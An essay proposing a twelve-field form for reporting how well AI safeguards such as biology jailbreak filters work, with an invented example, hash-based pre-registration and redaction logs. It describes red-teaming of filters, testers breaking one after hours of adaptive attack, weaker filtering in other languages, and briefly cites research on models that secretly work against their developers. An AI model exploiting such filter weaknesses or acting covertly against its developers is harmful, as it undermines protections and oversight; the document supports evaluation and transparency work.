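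## How an AI developer should report safeguard effectiveness

Developers can publish more than the law requires. Since early 2025, several groups have proposed what AI developers should measure or report about their safety tests. Together, these proposals cover most of what a form for reporting how well a safeguard works would need, though no single proposal is a complete form.

### What the existing proposals require

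Two of the proposals are about safeguards. Under the UK AI Security Institute's principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release and justifies its conclusion. This order is useful because the developer must write down the requirement before weighing the evidence, but the developer still decides which numbers to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's mitigation report is a guide to practice that covers the kinds of safeguards developers use and ways of testing them, but it does not list figures to disclose.

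The most detailed standard is for capability tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a developer reports, among other things, the number of questions, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the confidence intervals, how it checked the grader and what result would have changed its conclusion. A reviewer scores the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The researchers consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and had five people score two real reports to find ambiguous wording.

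STREAM needs several changes before it fits safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and they warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. They prefer human experts as the baseline, but the natural baseline for a filter is the same model without it. STREAM also has no criterion for false positives or for attacks that people discover after release. Even on capability tests, a high score is evidence only of good reporting, because a developer can get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it well enough for readers to see the flaws.

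Two further proposals have similar names. EvalCards, from November 2025, is a format for summarising evaluation results of any kind. Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, is a system that automatically collects published results and flags what is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) based the system on 52 papers about evaluation practice and interviews with people who run or use evaluations, then applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models.

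At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had reported comparable results, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a result for that model on that benchmark, so readers had nothing to compare it with. These figures cover AI benchmarks in general and don't measure how well developers report on safeguards, but they suggest that a format without required fields would leave many gaps. Reuel and colleagues deliberately made every field optional because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

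Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers how to design, run and report tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The company recommends measuring both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, it also recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the test settings so that others can repeat the work. These recommendations apply well to safeguards, but they mainly concern how a model responds. A developer that tests a separate filter must also report which safeguard layers were on and how hard the attackers tried.

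Anthropic acknowledges in the same post that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests someone built. By its own recommendations, Anthropic should have included rates for both kinds of error, with intervals, in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 four days earlier.

### Twelve fields

The form below draws on these proposals and on the errors that have distorted published figures in AI and other industries. It is not an adopted standard, and no developer has tried it.

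| Field | What the developer publishes | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and harm | What the safeguard prevents, and for which users | Applying a result for one harm to another |
| 2. Version and settings | What it tested, and how the released product differs | Crediting a product with another configuration's results |
| 3. Attacker and effort | Skill, hours, attempts, and whether attackers could adapt | Mistaking a weak attack for a strong filter |
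| 4. Test cases | Number, origin, and whether the filter's builders had seen them | Tuning to the test, or counting near-duplicates as separate evidence |
| 5. Definition of failure | What counts as a failure, in what unit, and which result would have blocked release | Moving the threshold after seeing the result |
| 6. Grader | Who or what graded the answers, and how often people disagreed with it | Mistaking the grader's errors for the filter's performance |
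| 7. Counts | Failures, total and 95% interval | Treating luck as improvement |
| 8. False positives | Harmless requests blocked, overall and on related topics | Making a filter look better by blocking more |
| 9. Baseline | The result of the same test without the safeguard | Crediting the filter with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway |
| 10. Other tests | Every other test of this safeguard, with its result | Publishing only the best result |
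| 11. Later failures and corrections | A dated list | Relying on an outdated figure |
| 12. Testers, funding and editing | Who ran the test, who paid, and who could change or block the report | Mistaking a report the developer controlled for an independent one |

For the first field, Batalis's *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) suggests two questions she learned from discussing biology papers: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? A claim should also be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying a developer's stated safety claims. The proposal concerns models that secretly work against their developers, but the method also suits filters, probably better, because a filter's failures are easier to define.

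Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after answering. On Fable 5, the technique flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues state the denominator clearly, but a reader who remembers only the 78% may take it for the share of all misuse that the technique catches.

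Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them. Self-assessment would catch 546 (78%) of those 700. It might catch none of the other 300 or all of them, so its true detection rate could be from 54.6% to 84.6% (author's calculation). The stronger classifier could plausibly miss harmful conversations, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. A claim such as "agrees with our stronger classifier on 78% of its flags" would be much harder to misread.

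The second field is necessary because test results often don't carry over from one product to another. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying for grants, advises against testing a model through its programming interface to measure the risk from a consumer chatbot. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. A developer can't remove that uncertainty, but it can list the known differences between the tested and released versions.

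A developer should state whether it counts failures by answer, by conversation or by some other unit. Anthropic gives a model a failing grade if it produces an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation, according to Business Standard. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, about 9.6% of ten-answer conversations will fail (1 − 0.99¹⁰, author's calculation), so a developer could report either figure for the same model. Anthropic's rule works better for attacks that build up gradually, such as when a user presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative.

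In the same field, the developer reports what result would have blocked release, which is the kind of threshold thezvi asked Anthropic for. To get full credit under STREAM, the developer must also report whether it set its thresholds before or after running the test.

The number of people who should check the grader depends on what the developer wants to know. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations in which the usual three to five raters per answer were often too few. Capturing the full range of opinion generally took more than ten. If only the majority verdict matters, checking many answers with a few raters each works better. Most safeguard tests need only the majority verdict, so two or three experts per answer is a reasonable choice if the developer reports how often they disagreed.

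Anthropic suggests, as a rough guide, at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-turn wellbeing tests and 100 for complex conversations. If these tests found no failures, the upper bounds on the failure rate would be about 0.3% and 3% respectively (author's calculation, using the rule of three). Both sample sizes are sensible minimums, but neither is large enough to support a claim that a filter stops 99.9% of attacks.

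METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is a good model for the last field. Jurkovic and colleagues state in a few lines at the top what Anthropic had the right to veto or redact and what they changed in response to its feedback. Readers need both facts because outside evaluators work under what NPR calls a lopsided power dynamic.

### The form for an invented filter

Suppose a developer advertises that its biology filter "blocks 99% of misuse attempts." The completed form might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

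| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim and harm | The filter makes it harder for people without laboratory training to get instructions for biological weapons from our chatbot. It isn't designed to stop an expert who needs one missing detail. |
| 2. Version and settings | We tested filter 2.0 in the public chatbot from 7 to 18 September 2026. Customers have 2.1, which also blocks two jailbreaks from the test. We reran the fixed test on 2.1 and got the same result. We haven't repeated the red-teaming. |
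| 3. Attacker and effort | Fixed test: one attempt per prompt. Red-teaming: 20 experienced testers, 800 hours in total, free to adapt and with no account suspensions. |
| 4. Test cases | 500 English prompts, each with a different harmful request. Contractors wrote them using 25 public jailbreak techniques. The filter team hadn't seen them. |
| 5. Definition of failure | Fixed test: an answer with at least one correct, specific step towards a weapon, even if the filter then cuts it off. Red-teaming: one method that gets detailed answers to at least eight of ten set questions. More than 20 failures in the fixed test, or a successful method within 20 hours of one tester's work, would have blocked release. |
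| 6. Grader | An AI model marked five answers as harmful. Two biologists checked every answer, agreed on those five and found three more. |
| 7. Counts | Fixed test: 8 failures in 500 attempts, or 1.6% (95% interval 0.7% to 3.1%). Red-teaming: two of the 20 testers succeeded, after 31 and 44 hours. |
| 8. False positives | The filter blocked 150 of 5,000 harmless biology questions, or 3.0% (2.5% to 3.5%). It flagged 900 of a million live requests, and reviewers judged 240 of a random 300 flags to be mistakes. |
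| 9. Baseline | With the filter off and refusal training on, 190 of the same 500 attempts succeeded. |
| 10. Other tests | One. Of 200 prompts in Spanish and Mandarin, 14 succeeded, or 7.0% (3.9% to 11.5%). |
| 11. Later failures and corrections | 12 October: a user reported a new jailbreak, which we blocked on 15 October. 20 October: we corrected the false positives in field 8 from 105 to 150 after finding a logging error. |
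| 12. Testers, funding and editing | We ran the fixed test. An outside firm ran the red-teaming for a fixed fee. We could correct errors and redact attack methods but couldn't block publication. |

The advertised 99% block rate accurately reflects the AI grader's count of five failures in 500 attempts. The biologists' checks raise that count to eight, which lowers the block rate only slightly, to 98.4%, but is a 60% increase in failures.

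The baseline makes a bigger difference. Without the filter, 310 of the 500 attempts would have failed because the model refused or gave a useless answer. The filter reduced successful attacks from 190 to 8, or by about 96%, which is a better measure of what it adds than the 99%.

Some readers would care more about other entries. A university would look at the 3% of harmless biology questions that the filter blocks. Across all live requests, the estimated rate of mistaken blocks is only 0.07% (80% of 900 blocks per million requests), so an office that never asks about biology would hardly notice the filter. A regulator would probably care most about the two testers who broke the filter and its weaker results in Spanish and Mandarin, both of which the one-line claim omits.

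The form also makes the remaining weaknesses easier to find. The eight failures may come from only a few jailbreak techniques, which would make the interval too narrow, so a careful reader would ask how many techniques there were. Nobody has red-teamed the version that customers use. The developer wrote its own release rule, and someone could reasonably argue that a filter a skilled tester can break in 31 hours doesn't protect well enough against biological weapons misuse.

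### Committing to a test in advance

A developer that fills in all twelve fields after seeing its results can still choose the most favorable definition of failure. It can rule this out by committing to a plan before the test. Reuel and colleagues leave such commitments out of their cards and refer developers to registries, where researchers file a dated plan with an outside body. Some registries keep a plan private for a time.

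If even a private filing is too sensitive, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, 64 of them in the case of the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given string. The procedure has five steps:

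1. The developer writes the plan. It specifies the version, the test prompts, the number of attempts, the definition of failure, the grader, the date on which testing will stop and the result that would block release.
2. It adds a long random number to the file. Suppose the plan were a standard template in which only the release threshold was secret. Without the random number, an outsider could hash the template with every threshold from 1 to 500 and see which string matched.
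3. It hashes the file and publishes the string somewhere that fixes the date, such as a public archive that the developer can't edit.
4. It runs the test and records any departure from the plan.
5. It publishes the plan and the random number with the results. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the string matches. If the prompts are dangerous, an outside evaluator can do this check on the full file and publish the outcome.

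Plans sometimes have to change, as when a software error was found in Anthropic's 2025 bounty. The developer should then report two results, one under the original plan and one with the correction, and explain the difference.

A matching hash proves that the plan existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but it doesn't prove that the developer ran the test only after that date. A developer could test privately, find a set of prompts on which its filter does well and then commit to that set. To prevent this, an outsider can choose the prompts after the developer has committed to the rest of the plan.

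A developer could also publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the plan with the best result. A numbered public list of hashes helps if the developer promises to reveal every plan by a fixed date, because readers could then see that nine plans were still undisclosed and ask why. But committing to a plan in advance can't make an easy test harder or stop a developer from inventing its results.

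Vague plans are another problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a public commitment from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method was to match or beat the combined efforts of all its bug bounty participants by 1 January 2027. Anthropic said it would judge success by whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

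Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Publishing the goal, the deadline and the type of comparison in advance was better than announcing a success afterwards. But Anthropic did not quantify "more substantial", so it could decide after seeing the findings how to weigh one serious jailbreak against ten minor ones. A firmer plan would have specified a score for each kind of jailbreak.

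### Objections to the form

Most of the twelve fields don't contain anything an attacker could use, though security teams will worry that they do. For example, knowing that a developer ran 500 prompts and counted eight failures doesn't help anyone write a prompt that gets past the safeguard. A developer should keep working jailbreaks, the test prompts and the rules for suspending accounts out of the public version, because attackers could use them.

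Some entries fall in between. If the invented developer publishes its 7% failure rate for Spanish and Mandarin, it tells attackers which languages to try. It could fix the weakness before publishing the result, as software companies commonly do with security flaws. A fixed deadline for publication, such as 90 days, would stop the delay from becoming permanent. If the developer can't fix the weakness in time, publishing may still help attackers, but they can also find a weakness in a major language themselves, and customers who rely on the filter have a reason to know about it.

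One commercial objection to openness is that it makes candid firms look worse, and this is largely true as long as the form is voluntary. A competitor of the invented developer could advertise "99% blocked" and leave the rest of the form blank, while the invented developer admits that two people broke its filter. Candour earns some credit in rankings such as the Future of Life Institute's, but few customers choose a product on that basis.

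A common form would help somewhat by making gaps visible. A buyer who sees one completed form and another with eight blank fields can ask the second company about them. Large customers and governments could require the same fields from every supplier without first agreeing on a common test or a passing score. Even a competitor with a worse filter would then have to disclose how it had measured the filter's effectiveness.

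If every buyer looks at the failure rate on the same 500 prompts, developers will tend to train on similar prompts, and the rate will improve faster than the filter does. A related problem is that a model may have seen old questions in training, which is why Anthropic recommends new and varied test data. A developer can publish its method and counts while keeping the prompts secret, and write a new set for each release. It should also run the previous version of the filter on the new set, so that readers can tell whether the filter got better or the prompts got easier.

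Developers can also try to satisfy the form without providing useful evidence. For example, a developer could reach a recommended 1,000 prompts by writing 20 versions of each of 50 prompts. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But a developer can answer a specific question truthfully and unhelpfully, so someone outside the company still has to read the form critically.

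The last common objection is that reporting takes time, and safety teams already work to tight launch schedules. McCaslin and colleagues found, when they wrote example answers, that many criteria take only a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. Writing up a test takes much less time than running it. In the invented example, the two biologists had to check 36 answers from the test with the filter on and perhaps 220 with it off. At ten minutes per answer, that is about 43 hours each (author's calculation). The red-teaming took another 800 hours. A company that finds this too much work is objecting to the testing rather than the reporting. It can run a smaller test, and filling in a form about it would take an afternoon.

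### Public and confidential versions

Anthropic already shows evaluators confidential information and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. The same approach works for a safeguard form, as long as readers can see what the developer removed.

The public summary should be short enough for a launch page. The summary for the invented filter could read: "In September 2026, 8 of 500 English attack prompts got harmful biology answers past our filter, compared with 190 without it. Two of 20 skilled testers broke it, the faster one in 31 hours. It blocks about 3% of harmless biology questions." The developer should add the results in other languages as soon as it is safe to publish them, and should include the complete form, apart from any redactions, in the system card.

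Evaluators and regulators would get a fuller version with the prompts, the answers, the working jailbreaks, the grader's instructions and the raw logs. They could then check whether the eight failures were the only ones, look for near-duplicate prompts, and decide whether the definition of failure was reasonable. STREAM usefully allows a developer to leave a sensitive detail out of its public report without losing points if it shares the detail with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. The statement should specify what the party checked, because "we have seen the confidential report" could mean anything from a quick look to a full recount.

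The public version should also include a log of the redactions. Each entry needs to be detailed enough for readers to judge whether the reason is plausible:

| What the developer removed | Reason | Who has seen it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 500 attack prompts | Could help attackers | Outside evaluator | When the test set is retired |
| Two working jailbreaks | Could help attackers | Outside evaluator, government institute | 90 days after the fix |
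| Name of the red-teaming firm's other clients | Commercial confidentiality | Nobody outside the firm | None planned |

The third entry is the most questionable because the firm's other clients could give it a conflict of interest, and no outsider has checked them. Readers can notice this only because the log includes the entry. The log should also record any redaction that an evaluator disputes, as METR may already do publicly under Anthropic's new terms.

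Counts should almost never appear in the log of withheld information. A developer may have a good reason to withhold how somebody broke its filter, but it is hard to think of one for withholding how many people tried.

### Where a small developer should start

A small company may have one engineer for all its safety testing and no budget for outside testers. It should still answer the questions that cost nothing, and then add the checks that improve the figure most for the time they take. A sensible order is:

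1. Definition of failure, together with the claim and harm. Without these, none of the numbers has a clear meaning.
2. Counts. The company already has them, and readers can calculate the interval themselves.
3. Version and settings.
4. Attacker and effort. "Nobody has tried adaptive attacks" is a useful entry.
5. False positives, from a few hundred harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.
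6. Baseline, which takes one more automated run with the filter off.
7. Grader. The engineer can read every answer that got through, plus a sample of the rest if there are too many.
8. Other tests.
9. Testers, funding and editing. For most small companies, this is one sentence saying that they did everything themselves.
10. Origin of the test cases.
11. Later failures and corrections, which the company can start recording on the day of release.

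This order differs slightly from Anthropic's. According to Ryan, the company's three priorities are to define what to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement and report uncertainty. The first priority is the same here, but raw counts come before intervals because readers can calculate an interval from "8 of 500" but can't recover the counts from "98.4%". The grader check comes after the baseline only because it takes longer. A company whose filter lets through only 20 answers can read them all in a morning and should do that first.

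Many small developers build on a larger company's model and can't change its refusal training, but they can test their product with their own filter on and off and report the difference. For safeguards they don't control, they should name the supplier's model version, link to the supplier's test results, and warn readers if the supplier used different settings. They should rerun their own test whenever the supplier changes the model, because the old figure no longer describes the product their customers use.
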